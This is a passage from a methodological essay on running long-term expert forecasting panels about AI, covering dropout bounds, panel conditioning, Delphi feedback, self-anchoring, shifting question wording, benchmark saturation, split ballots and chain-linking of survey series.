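*Bounds* give a range for the original panel's average revision without assuming that the leavers resemble the stayers on average. Engelberg, Manski and Williams proposed replacing each missing forecast with a low and a high value, chosen so that no assumed change is more extreme than those observed. Suppose the 80 stayers' revisions averaged 2.5 points and ranged from −5 to +15. If every leaver had moved by −5, the average revision of the original 100 would be 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 5, or 1 point. If every leaver had moved by +15, it would be 5 points. The original group's average forecast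 therefore rose under either assumption.

The range widens quickly as more people leave. If 40 experts had left instead of 20, the same calculation would give a range from −0.5 to +7.5, and the analysts couldn't say whether the average had risen or fallen. LEAP's repeated question probably has the same problem. If up to a third of the experts are missing, and each could have moved by one level in either direction, the original group's average change is anywhere from −0.20 to +0.47. The real bounds would be wider, since some members moved by more than one level. The reported rise may still be right, but it depends partly on the assumption that the missing experts were not very different from those who stayed.

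*Exit questions* replace some of the assumptions with data. The institute asks each departing member for one or two updated forecasts and her reason for leaving. Suppose 12 of the 20 departing members answer, and their forecasts have risen by 4 points on average. Only eight members' forecasts are then missing, and the bounds narrow from 1–5 points to about 2.1–3.7. If most members say they are leaving because of a new baby or a new job in an unrelated field, their departure probably has little to do with their views on AI. If they say the questions miss what is happening, the institute should worry about the answers it is still receiving.

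| Method | Estimated change | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare everyone who answered each time | −2.0 points | Turnover has nothing to do with people's forecasts |
| Matched reporting | +2.5 points | Leavers would have moved as much as stayers |
| Weights for dropout | +3.0 points | Leavers would have moved as much as stayers with similar first answers |
| Bounds | +1.0 to +5.0 points | No leaver would have moved further than the most extreme stayers |
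| Bounds with 12 exit answers | +2.1 to +3.7 points | The same, for the eight leavers who gave no answer |

Many people stop replying without saying that they are leaving, and they will probably ignore exit questions sent in a farewell email. The institute can improve its chances of getting answers by asking people when they join to agree to a short exit interview, and by contacting them after one or two missed waves, while they still remember the project.

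None of these methods brings in experts who have entered the field since the panel began. To include them, an institute needs a *refreshment sample*, a new group that it recruits partway through. The CFO Survey recruits continuously, and its staff phone possible members in random order so that each has the same chance of a call. An AI panel could update its lists of highly cited authors, lab employees and policy researchers every year and invite some of the people added.

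The institute should publish the newcomers' first answers separately before adding them to the average. If those answers differ from the stayers', the field may have changed, or the stayers may have become unusual, perhaps because they have answered so many surveys. A second refreshment group would help show which. LEAP invited only a few randomly chosen people from each think tank, so some of their colleagues were eligible in 2025 but weren't invited. The institute could invite some of them in 2028, together with people who have entered the field since. If the colleagues agree with the stayers and the recent entrants don't, the field has probably changed.

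## Does being asked again change the answer?

Answering a survey can change how someone answers the next one. This effect, called *panel conditioning*, can move a panel's forecast even when its members stay the same and nothing relevant has happened in the world. Studies of households forecasting inflation provide good evidence of it, and Delphi experiments show how other people's answers influence a second reply. None of these studies involved experts forecasting AI, so we can only infer the size of the effect in a panel like LEAP.

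### Four ways an earlier survey can affect an answer

Suppose an economist forecast last October that AI will assist 20% of US working hours in 2040. Given the evidence she has now, her best estimate would be 40%. Four things could influence the forecast she gives this October.

| Mechanism | What she does | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Reads about AI at work because she expects the question again | Towards the published evidence, which could be up or down |
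| Self-anchoring | Starts from her old 20% and moves only part of the way to 40% | Towards 20%, so too low |
| Group influence | Sees that the panel's median is 25% and moves towards it | Towards 25%, so too low |
| Fatigue | Copies her old answer, or types a round number to finish quickly | Towards 20% if she copies, otherwise random |

Learning probably makes her forecast better. It is still a bias if the institute wants to know what experts in general think, because experts outside the panel did no extra reading.

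Group influence can shift a panel's average even when there is no news. Suppose five experts forecast 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 60%, see the median of 15%, and each move 40% of the way towards it. The median stays at 15%, but the average falls from 23.4% to 20%, because the expert at 60% moves the most. If the median they see is a year old, it also pulls everyone back towards last year's opinion. LEAP's published results could have the same effect on members who read them.

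### What repeated questions do to household forecasts

Every month the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about 1,300 US households what inflation they expect. Respondents stay for up to twelve months, and about 150 new people join each month. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, used this overlap to compare newer and more experienced respondents in the same months. They measured how far each person's answers moved from their first answer, after removing changes that everyone shared. Their main estimates include only people who completed all twelve interviews, so that dropout couldn't produce the result.

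After a single interview, people lowered their forecast of next year's inflation by 1.2 percentage points on average. By the twelfth interview, they had lowered it by 2.6 points, and their uncertainty was 34% smaller. Inflation was around 1.5% a year for much of the survey period, so the survey's effect by the twelfth interview was larger than inflation itself.

Kim and Binder think the questions drew people's attention to inflation. Once someone has struggled to say what inflation will be, she may look up the figure or notice it in the news. Several of their results fit this explanation. People who were very unsure at the start revised the most. The effect was much smaller for questions about respondents' own earnings, which they already followed closely. Repeat respondents' forecasts were more closely related than new respondents' to the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning inflation.

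Repeat respondents also made smaller errors, but this proves little on its own. People usually overestimate inflation, so anything that lowered their answers would have reduced their errors. The Michigan Survey of Consumers, which interviews some people again after six months, allows a better test because it goes back to 1978. In most years repeat respondents gave lower forecasts than new ones, but in 2021, when inflation was rising sharply, theirs were 0.37 points higher. A habit of giving lower answers couldn't explain the 2021 result.

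People's beliefs may instead have stayed the same while they got better at putting them into numbers. Kim and Binder consider this less likely, because the effect varies with events, but they can't rule it out. If people learn between interviews, their first answers represent the public best, but if they only get better at reporting, their later answers do. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that analysts shouldn't use anything after the first interview, which makes sense only if learning is the main explanation.

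An institute that studies revisions can cancel out conditioning by subtracting one wave from the next, but only if conditioning is constant. Researchers who described the New York Fed's survey argued that because people join and leave at a steady rate, the panel's mix of experience stays the same, and monthly changes should reflect real changes in belief. Kim and Binder found that this can fail. When the price of oil halved between July 2014 and February 2015, new respondents' inflation forecasts reacted about 50% more strongly to gasoline prices than those of the most experienced respondents. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new respondents expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while everyone else expected 2.4%.

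Experienced members of an AI panel could likewise react less than their colleagues to a striking product launch. Their response might show better judgement, but the institute couldn't present it as the field's reaction.

The effect is smaller when surveys are further apart or respondents know more to begin with. Over the whole Michigan series, the gap between new and repeat respondents averaged only 0.3 points. In a quarterly survey of US firms, executives' forecasts were 0.20 to 0.33 points lower six months after their first answer, while forecasts from the New York Fed's households were about 2.2 points lower after a similar time. Conditioning also doesn't affect every subject. Kim and Binder cite a study of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, in which only about 12% of the core questions examined showed conditioning, when chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance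 level used.

LEAP's members probably resemble the executives more than the households. They also see background figures on the form, so they do some of their learning before their first answer. But they aren't experts on everything LEAP asks about, and a machine-learning researcher may know as little about drug sales as a typical household knows about inflation. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts expect most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expect less than 10%. If members read up between waves, forecasts on a question like that could move a lot without any change in the pharmaceutical industry.

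The closest thing to a test among AI researchers is the 2019 survey, in which the small recontacted group gave a later date for human-level AI than first-time respondents did. The gap can't be attributed to conditioning, because the two groups' questions weren't identical and people who agree to answer twice may differ from those who don't.

### What makes people change their answers in a Delphi?

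Organisers of a Delphi deliberately repeat questions, and experimenters have used the method to separate the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effect of seeing other people's answers. Rowe and Wright (1996) asked people to forecast economic and political events under three Delphi-like procedures, one of which gave no feedback. Accuracy rose in all three, so part of the improvement seems to come from thinking about the question again.

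*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examined the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence in how people revise their judgments. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), the study found that feedback made answers more accurate than they were without it. When members of a longitudinal panel revise their answers accurately, part of the change may therefore come from the feedback rather than from events since the last wave.

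People also follow feedback when it is wrong. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, found that forecasters moved towards the majority whether or not it was correct. Those in a minority, or with little confidence, were the most likely to change. Giving people one another's reasons as well as their numbers made little difference to the final forecasts, even though the better reasons tended to come with the more accurate forecasts. Sharing reasons may therefore not stop members from following the majority.

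In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) recruited 252 people online and asked each of them ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After each answer, the participant saw 6 to 18 answers that other people had given earlier, with reasons, and could then revise. The researchers always chose twice as many answers that opposed the participant's as answers that supported it.

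They expected more people to change their minds as the group grew, at least up to a point. Instead, the share who did fell between groups of 7 and 10, then rose again as groups grew to 19. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to switch, but initial confidence, which had mattered in the 2011 study, made no detectable difference. Group size also had no effect on whether the changes improved accuracy. Because every participant faced an opposing majority, the experiment can't show how many would have changed their answers on a second look without one.

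Anonymity removes only some of the social pressure. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright argue that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status when it is not a valid sign of expertise, and that consensus itself remains persuasive.

The pull of feedback also depends on how much people disagree at the start. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, by MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, found no evidence that the type of feedback mattered in a Delphi about which outcomes prostate cancer trials should measure, but most participants had agreed from the beginning. Experts on AI disagree much more, which leaves more room for feedback to move them. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020), an analysis of three surveys, identified time to reflect as another important reason for changes between rounds,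 besides seeing other people's scores. Members of a monthly or yearly panel have plenty of time to reflect.

### A sudden change of mind can look gradual

People also hold on to their own earlier answers. In experiments by Yaniv and colleagues (2012), people who first formed their own estimate stuck to it and made poorer use of others' opinions. Those experiments concerned advice, not forecasts repeated over years, but the same habit would seriously distort a panel looking for slow change.

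Suppose an expert believes in October 2026 that AI will assist 20% of working hours in 2040. Early in 2027 a new study convinces her that it will be 40%, and her view never changes again. But when the panel asks her again each October, she starts from her last answer and moves only 30% of the way to 40%.

| Survey | Her real view | Her answer | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 20% | |
| 2027 | 40% | 26% | +6 |
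| 2028 | 40% | 30.2% | +4.2 |
| 2029 | 40% | 33.1% | +2.9 |

After *n* surveys her answer is 40 − 20 × 0.7ⁿ, so she needs seven surveys to get within two points of her real view. If all 300 panel members behaved like this, the institute would report that expectations had climbed steadily for three years, even though everyone had changed their minds within a few weeks in 2027. The institute's own method would have produced the slow change it was looking for. The institute would also have told policymakers in 2027 that experts expected 26% when they expected 40%.

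A panel whose views really moved from 20% to 26%, 30.2% and 33.1% would give the same answers as a self-anchoring one. Each revision is 70% of the one before, which is a hint of self-anchoring, but real opinions also settle down after a burst of news. An analyst with only three noisy revisions per question couldn't tell the two apart.

Analysts could undo the distortion if they knew what share of the gap people close. They would divide each revision by that share, here 0.3, and add the result to the previous answer, which gives 20 + 6 ÷ 0.3 = 40 in 2027 and 26 + 4.2 ÷ 0.3 = 40 in 2028. If they wrongly assumed that people close half the gap, they would get 32%, 34.4% and 36.1%, which still shows a gradual rise where there was none. The institute therefore has to measure the share rather than guess it.

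### When small steps are a sign of skill

Small revisions are arguably nothing to worry about. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 probability forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. It measured how often forecasters updated, how large their updates were, and how often they restated their previous forecast. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones made rare, large revisions or kept confirming their first judgement.

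Frequent updating may simply be what knowledgeable people do, since the frequent updaters tended to know more about the subjects. An experiment that the researchers describe in Scientific American provides slightly stronger evidence. They gave a one-hour training session to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random. The trained group then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate. The training may have improved accuracy in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that small steps help.

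On this view, a careful forecaster could have moved from 20% to 26%, then 30.2%, then 33.1%. Evidence about AI at work arrives gradually, and someone who jumped to 40% after one impressive study would often have to lower the estimate later.

However, people in the tournament could update whenever they liked. Someone who closes 30% of the gap every week closes 97% of it in ten weeks, while someone who closes 30% once a year needs ten years. A careful forecaster who makes many small updates in her head between one October and the next should report their sum, which may be large. Small annual revisions are therefore a good sign only if the year's evidence was modest.

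The finding about people who restate old forecasts is easier to apply. An institute could count how often each member repeats exactly the same number, and check whether members who do so more often do worse on resolved questions.

### How an institute could measure the bias

Kim and Binder could separate the effects of experience and news because new people joined every month. This is much harder if everybody joins at about the same time, as LEAP's first 339 experts did. When nearly every member is answering for the eighth time, analysts have almost no newcomers to compare them with, so they can't tell the effect of seven earlier surveys from the effect of events in the meantime.

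A *fresh control group* fixes this. Its members answer a question for the first time while the panel answers it again. In the self-anchoring example, the newcomers would say 40% in 2027 and the panel 26%. If opinion had really moved gradually, both groups would say 26%. Newcomers may differ from existing members in other ways, so it is best to recruit everyone at once and randomly choose who starts now and who starts in a year. Analysts would still have to check that dropout hadn't made the groups different by then.

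A control group has to be fairly large. If experts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has 150 people, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Groups of that size are large enough to reveal the 14-point gap in the example, but not a bias of two points. The institute also gives up half of its first-year answers.

A *rotating panel* repeats the comparison in every wave, because some members are always new. It can therefore show whether conditioning changes over time, as conditioning did when oil prices fell. Finding enough experts is difficult, however. An institute that replaced a quarter of a 300-member panel each year would need 75 new experts annually. At LEAP's participation rate of about 7%, it would have to invite more than 1,000 people every year. Nobody would stay longer than four years either, so no member could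 follow a ten-year change from start to finish. As a compromise, Kim and Binder suggest recruiting more first-time respondents in each wave and inviting only some of them back. They also suggest leaving more time between surveys, though an AI panel already has few surveys and would then have fewer.

Showing the earlier answer to a random half of the members is the cheapest design because it needs no extra people. Suppose members who see their old answer of 20% now answer 26%, while those who don't see it answer 32%. Showing the old answer has then lowered the forecast by six points. Even if the two halves give the same average, the panel could still be anchored, because some members will remember their old answers. Analysts should compare the average revision in each half, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, rather than the typical size of a revision regardless of direction.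 People who can't see their old answer will often type a slightly different number by accident, which looks like a change of mind in individual records but mostly cancels out in the average.

The institute can run a second lottery at the same time to decide which experts see the group's median. With 300 experts, the two lotteries create four groups of about 75, but each lottery still compares about 150 people with 150 others.

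Fatigue needs a different test. The institute can randomly place a repeated question at the beginning of the survey for some members and at the end for others. If members who see it at the end copy their old answers more often, they are probably tired rather than still convinced of those answers. LEAP already records how long members take and collects their written explanations, so it could also check whether the explanations get shorter as the share of unchanged forecasts rises.

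## How can questions stay comparable while AI changes?

A panel can keep every member and stop them clinging to old answers, yet still produce a misleading record because its questions don't stay comparable. The meanings of words broaden, benchmarks stop being informative, forecast dates get closer, and readers misunderstand what members were asked. Any of these can shift a published forecast when nobody has changed their mind. Institutes can correct for most of them, but this usually takes up members' time or part of the sample.

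### Words that come to mean something else

Panelists may come to interpret the question about working hours differently even if its wording stays the same. An economist who says in 2026 that AI assists a fifth of working hours is probably thinking of people opening a chatbot. By 2032 every email program may suggest sentences by default, and she may count anyone who writes an email. Her estimate would then jump because her idea of "assisted" had widened.

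A small difference in meaning can shift forecasts by decades, as the AI Impacts surveys show. In the latest one, the forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2042, and a 50% chance of the automation of every occupation by 2098. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2022 and 2023 wording, in which both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

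Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and this difference could matter a lot. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that a war or a ban stops AI development for good. She ignores that risk when answering the HLMI question and names the year by which she is 50% sure. She includes it when answering the question about occupations, so she has to name the year by which she would be 71% sure if nothing went wrong (0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). If she is very unsure about the date, that year could be decades later.

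The order of the questions may matter too. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date, whereas the question about "every task" doesn't prompt respondents to think of a particular task. AI Impacts could test both explanations by giving some respondents the same preamble for each question, and others the occupations question without the earlier questions about specific jobs.

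Respondents may also regard a job as more than a bundle of tasks, or may ignore the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues, in a report on AI forecasts, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the question's wording. Respondents with only a minute or two to answer could easily make the same mistake.

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation shrank from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But both forecasts also moved closer to the present, and the gap hardly changed relative to how far away they were. Respondents put full automation 142 years away and HLMI 37 years away in 2022. The figures were 93 and 24 years in 2023, and 74 and 18 in 2024. Full automation was about four times as far away as HLMI in each survey, compared with 2.7 times in 2016. Three surveys aren't many, but they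 suggest that the occupations wording lengthens forecasts by a fairly constant proportion. If so, the shrinking gap is no sign that researchers are starting to treat the two milestones as one.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the task and occupation answers into a single estimate, which is convenient for anyone who needs one figure. I expect the separate series to be more useful for tracking change, because a shift that appears under both wordings is less likely to come from the wording.

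An institute can slow the drift by tying its terms to a date. In a LEAP question about the speed of AI progress, Murphy and colleagues count an AI system as inexpensive if it costs no more than a suitable human professional's 2025 salary for the same working time, and they generally judge its reliability against professionals in 2025. Members answering in 2030 can look up what an accountant earned in 2025, but they will find it harder to remember how often accountants made mistakes then.

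### Yardsticks that run out

Benchmarks can replace vague wording with a published score, but they do not stay useful for long. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch launched the tier with 50 problems in July 2025. In June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

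Either event would spoil a forecast series. If a fifth of the official answers in a test are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 80%, so an expert who forecasts 75% is predicting near-perfection. After the correction, the same 75% is a more cautious forecast. And once the best model scores close to 100%, the test can barely measure further progress.

Other benchmarks keep changing by design. In LEAP's fourth wave, members forecast the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the question will resolve to at least 33% even if models score lower on later sets. This is a sensible way to settle a forecast but a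 poor way to record progress, because a better model that scores 30% on harder problems would not change the result.

The figures that members see beside a question can also go out of date, sometimes within a wave. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. Members saw a baseline of 1.5 hours, which was correct when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours combines answers from before and after that update.

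A revised baseline causes more trouble when the question is asked again. LEAP's members gave their 18% forecast for work hours in 2030 after seeing a baseline of 2%, which the institute has since replaced with 4.1%. Nobody knows what they would have forecast with the newer figure, because that depends on how they reasoned. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would now forecast 37%. If she expected a rise of 16 points, she would forecast 20%. If she estimated the 2030 level directly, for example from the number of office jobs, she would have no reason to change her forecast. Members' written explanations, which the institute already has, are the best guide to which kind of reasoning was common.

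### Dates that draw nearer

Suppose an expert believes there is a 5% chance every year that some government will ban the training of very large AI systems. At the end of 2025 she says that such a ban is 54% likely by the end of 2040, because the chance of fifteen years without one is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. If no ban has come by the end of 2030, her answer falls to 40% because only ten years are left, even though she still believes the yearly chance is 5%.

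| Asked at the end of | Chance by the end of 2040 | Chance within 15 years | Year by which a ban is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54% | 54% | 2039 |
| 2030 | 40% | 54% | 2044 |
| 2035 | 23% | 54% | 2049 |

An institute that asked only the fixed-date question would report growing doubt, and one that asked only for a year would report a forecast date that kept moving later. The fixed-horizon question gives the right impression here. For something that grows steadily, such as the share of working hours, answers to the fixed-date question stay stable instead. The better form therefore depends on whether the subject is an event or a trend, and for many questions about AI, experts would also disagree about which it is.

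The effect is large when the deadline is near. In June 2026 LEAP's median expert put the chance of an official restriction on an AI system's initial release by 2030 at 50%. If the question runs to the end of that year, this implies a yearly chance of about 14%. If a panel still believed in that yearly chance a year later, and no such restriction had happened, it should answer 42%. If it answered 50% again, the published figure would be unchanged, but the implied yearly chance would have risen to 18%.

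This arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same every year. Many experts think that the big events will come late, when systems are more capable, and their answers should fall more slowly. An institute can allow for this by asking about two dates at once:

expected later answer = (chance by 2040 − chance by 2030) ÷ (1 − chance by 2030)

Suppose that in 2025 two experts both give a 54% chance that an event will happen by 2040, but one gives 23% for 2030 and the other 10%. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the first should then give 31 ÷ 77, or 40%, for 2040, and the second 44 ÷ 90, or 49%. Only the difference between these figures and their actual answers counts as a revision. LEAP often asks about several years already, so this method adds little work for many of its questions. The calculation assumes that each expert considered both original forecasts carefully, which is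 generous for a question near the end of a long survey.

The passage of time has the same effect on the AI Impacts dates. If researchers' views had not changed between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI would have moved slightly later, because another year had passed without HLMI. The date moved five years earlier, so their views probably shifted by a little more than five years.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

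The clearest case of misreading comes from LEAP's first wave. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Members then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress.

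In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported these results as probabilities, saying that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers soon objected that members had predicted the share of votes each scenario would get, not the chance that it would happen. An expert who is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous, with 30% of the panel choosing "rapid" and half choosing "moderate", should answer 30%. So should an expert who sees a 30% chance of a leap that everyone would call "rapid" and a 70% chance of an outcome that no one would. The first expert thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most popular choice, while the second thinks there is a 30% chance. A predicted share of votes equals a probability only if the panel would be unanimous whatever happened.

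Members may have been unsure what to write. Someone who saw a 51% chance of the unmistakable leap should expect an average share of 51%, but the single most likely share is 100%. Scoring by squared error favours answering 51%, while scoring by absolute error favours 100%.

Another objection was that the slowest scenario already included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and that members had no slower option. A co-author, writing in a personal capacity, replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. That is a fair defence of the wording. But it means that two people with very different views could both vote for "slow", one expecting AI to stagnate and the other thinking it has already done everything on the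 list.

The author also defended asking about future votes, because it lets the institute reward accuracy on a subject with no official statistic. The institute accepted the criticism of its reporting, and changed its online summary by 25 November and the paper by early December. Both now give the result as the share of panellists expected to choose each scenario. I think the critics were right, and the correction was quick. But the original answers can't be corrected, because nobody knows how many members wrote down a probability. If the institute asks again, some members will have followed the dispute and may answer differently just because they now understand the question.

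### Freezing the wording

The simplest way to keep questions comparable is never to change them. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in all its surveys, apart from additions and a few minor edits to keep task descriptions accurate. Before using the questions, it asked test respondents to talk through what they thought each one meant, which is worth doing if the wording has to last ten years. Its 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers included every task from the 2016 questionnaire, whether or not AI could already do it.

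Thirty-two task questions had the same wording in 2022 and 2023. Their 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Tasks such as folding laundry leave less room for interpretation than "every task" does. But their dates were also much closer to begin with and couldn't move as far, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the wording.

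Keeping the wording fixed also preserves its mistakes. AI Impacts has to keep two questions that produce dates 56 years apart, because changing either would break its series. LEAP would have to keep showing members a 2% baseline that it knows is out of date. Questions about finished tasks take up space that new ones could use. People's understanding of the same words can also change, so the economist with the email program would still come to read the question differently.

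### Old and new side by side

If an institute has to change a question, it can give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half in the same wave. Survey researchers call this a *split ballot*. Because the halves are random, any difference between their answers beyond sampling noise comes from the wording.

The format of a question can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents fixed years and asks for the probability of a milestone by each, and gives the other half fixed probabilities and asks for the years. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the first group put HLMI 34 years away and the second 17. If AI Impacts had used only the first format in one survey and only the second in the next, it could have reported a 17-year change of opinion that never happened. Because it uses both formats every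 time and combines the results, a change of format can't explain the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. Few questions about AI at work will be so sensitive, but finding out which ones are requires testing two versions.

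Zhang and her colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they reworded the definition of HLMI for their follow-up survey. A member of the team explained in a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* that people returning from 2016 had received exactly the same question as before. This kept the returning group's answers comparable, but the team couldn't measure the effect of the new wording because everyone who saw it was also new to the survey. They could have measured it by giving a random half of the newcomers the old question.

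A split ballot would suit the baseline for working hours. Half of the members could see the revised figure of 4.1%, and the other half could also see the 2%, labelled as an earlier estimate. If the halves answer 24% and 18%, the difference in baseline shifts the answer by about six points. However, only half the panel would answer each version. With two groups of 150, the margin of error is again about 3.4 points, so the institute would miss a small effect.

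Asking everyone both versions would give a more precise comparison, but people who have just answered 18% tend to make their second answer agree with their first. The institute would then underestimate the effect of the wording.

### Joining the two series

A split ballot gives the institute the figure it needs to connect the old record to the new one. Statisticians have the same problem when they replace one basket of goods in a price index with another. They solve it by *chain-linking*, which means measuring both baskets in one period and using the ratio to rescale the earlier figures.

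Suppose a panel forecasts the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2040. Until 2028, the question covers only tools that people open deliberately. That year, the institute writes a second version that also covers AI features built into other software, and gives each version to half of the panel.

| Survey | Old wording | New wording | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | | 25% |
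| 2027 | 24% | | 30% |
| 2028 | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| 2029 | | 40% | 40% |
| 2030 | | 44% | 44% |

The ratio in 2028 is 35 ÷ 28, or 1.25, so the institute multiplies the earlier forecasts by 1.25. Joining the two columns without this adjustment would show a rise from 20% to 44%, or 24 points. The linked series rises from 25% to 44%, or 19 points, and the other five points come from the change of definition.

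The institute could instead add the difference of seven points to the earlier forecasts, which would make the 2026 figure 27% and the rise 17 points. Asking both wordings for a second year would do little to settle which adjustment is better. The old wording would give 32% in 2029 under the ratio and 33% under the difference, and these are far too close to tell apart with half a panel answering each wording. The AI Impacts dates behaved more like a ratio, but they concern years rather than shares, so the institute should publish both results.

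Ratios also fail near 100%. An old forecast of 85%, multiplied by 1.25, becomes 106%. Linking the odds is safer for high percentages. The 2028 odds were 28 to 72 under the old wording and 35 to 65 under the new, or 1.38 times as high. Multiplying the odds of the 85% forecast by 1.38 gives 89%.

The link's accuracy depends on the data from the year in which the institute measured it. With a margin of 3.4 points on the difference, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.13 to 1.37, which puts the 2026 forecast between 22.6% and 27.4%. An institute that rewords a question three times in ten years accumulates three such errors. If each is about 12%, the combined margin is about 21%, which could hide a slow trend.

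Changing a question also makes it harder to track individual members. If a member answers the old version in 2027 and the new one in 2028, the difference between her answers may reflect the new version rather than a change in her view. If half of the panel switches in 2028 and the other half in 2029, each member loses one year-on-year comparison, but half of the panel still has one in each year.

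To keep a forecasting question comparable when its benchmark is replaced, an institute has to run models on both tests while the old one still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. For FrontierMath Tier 4, that period lasted little more than a year. The institute can't learn much from models that score nearly 100% on Tier 4, because their scores on a harder test could be anything. A ten-year panel should probably choose a benchmark's successor when it adopts the benchmark.

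### What democracy researchers do

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has the most elaborate method for handling shifting standards. It asks thousands of experts to rate features of government, such as press freedom, in nearly every country and over more than a century. Most experts rate only the country they know best, on a scale with a few steps, but a strict expert may give a 2 to the same conditions that a lenient one would give a 3.

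Suppose a strict expert gives Country X a 2 and another expert gives Country Y a 3. From these two ratings nobody can tell whether Y is freer or its expert more generous. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate other countries too, which it calls *bridging*. If the strict expert also gives Y a 2, then the two countries are probably alike, and she rates about one step lower than her colleague. A statistical model does this for all the experts at once. It estimates where each one draws the line between steps and how reliable each one is, and produces a score for every country and year with a range of uncertainty. (Political scientists still argue about how far to trust the resulting scores.)

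An AI panel would have to bridge years instead of countries. The institute could ask people who join in 2032 to estimate the share of hours that AI assisted both in 2026 and now. If they say 30% for 2026 and the members at the time said 20%, the newcomers probably count more things as assistance, although hindsight may also bias their estimate. V-Dem has a similar problem, since few people know two countries well and those who do may not be typical experts.

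V-Dem also uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented countries that experts rate on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same description, differences in the ratings show how people use the scale. In a question about working hours, a vignette might describe an accountant who never opens a chatbot but whose spreadsheet program checks her formulas automatically. Experts would then estimate how many of her eight hours AI assists.

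Suppose members' vignette answers average one hour in 2026 and three in 2030, while their forecasts for 2040 rise by 10 points. The institute can divide the panel by whether members' vignette answers changed. If forecasts rose by 4 points in the half whose answers stayed the same and by 16 in the other half, a broader idea of assistance probably explains much of the increase. This isn't proof, because heavy AI users might change both their definitions and their expectations. A vignette would also help with LEAP's question about AI's importance in 2040. If members placed the smartphone higher on Silver's scale each year, the institute should suspect that they were using the scale differently.

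Vignettes lengthen an already long survey. They also depend on members judging an invented accountant as they would a real one, which is hard to check. Vignettes can become dated too. By 2035, a member may struggle to picture an accountant who never uses a chatbot, or may find it odd that one still uses spreadsheets.

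## How can real revisions be told from noise?

Even if a panel keeps the same members and wording, its forecasts will still change a little between waves for no good reason. One member misreads a question, another types a number in a hurry, and everyone answers during a week when AI is front-page news. Economists who study professional forecasters use three tests that look for faults in how forecasts are revised. Two of them can be used before the outcome is known, so they suit questions about 2040. But all three need far more data than a young panel has, and sensible people can fail them.

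### Good forecasts shouldn't drift

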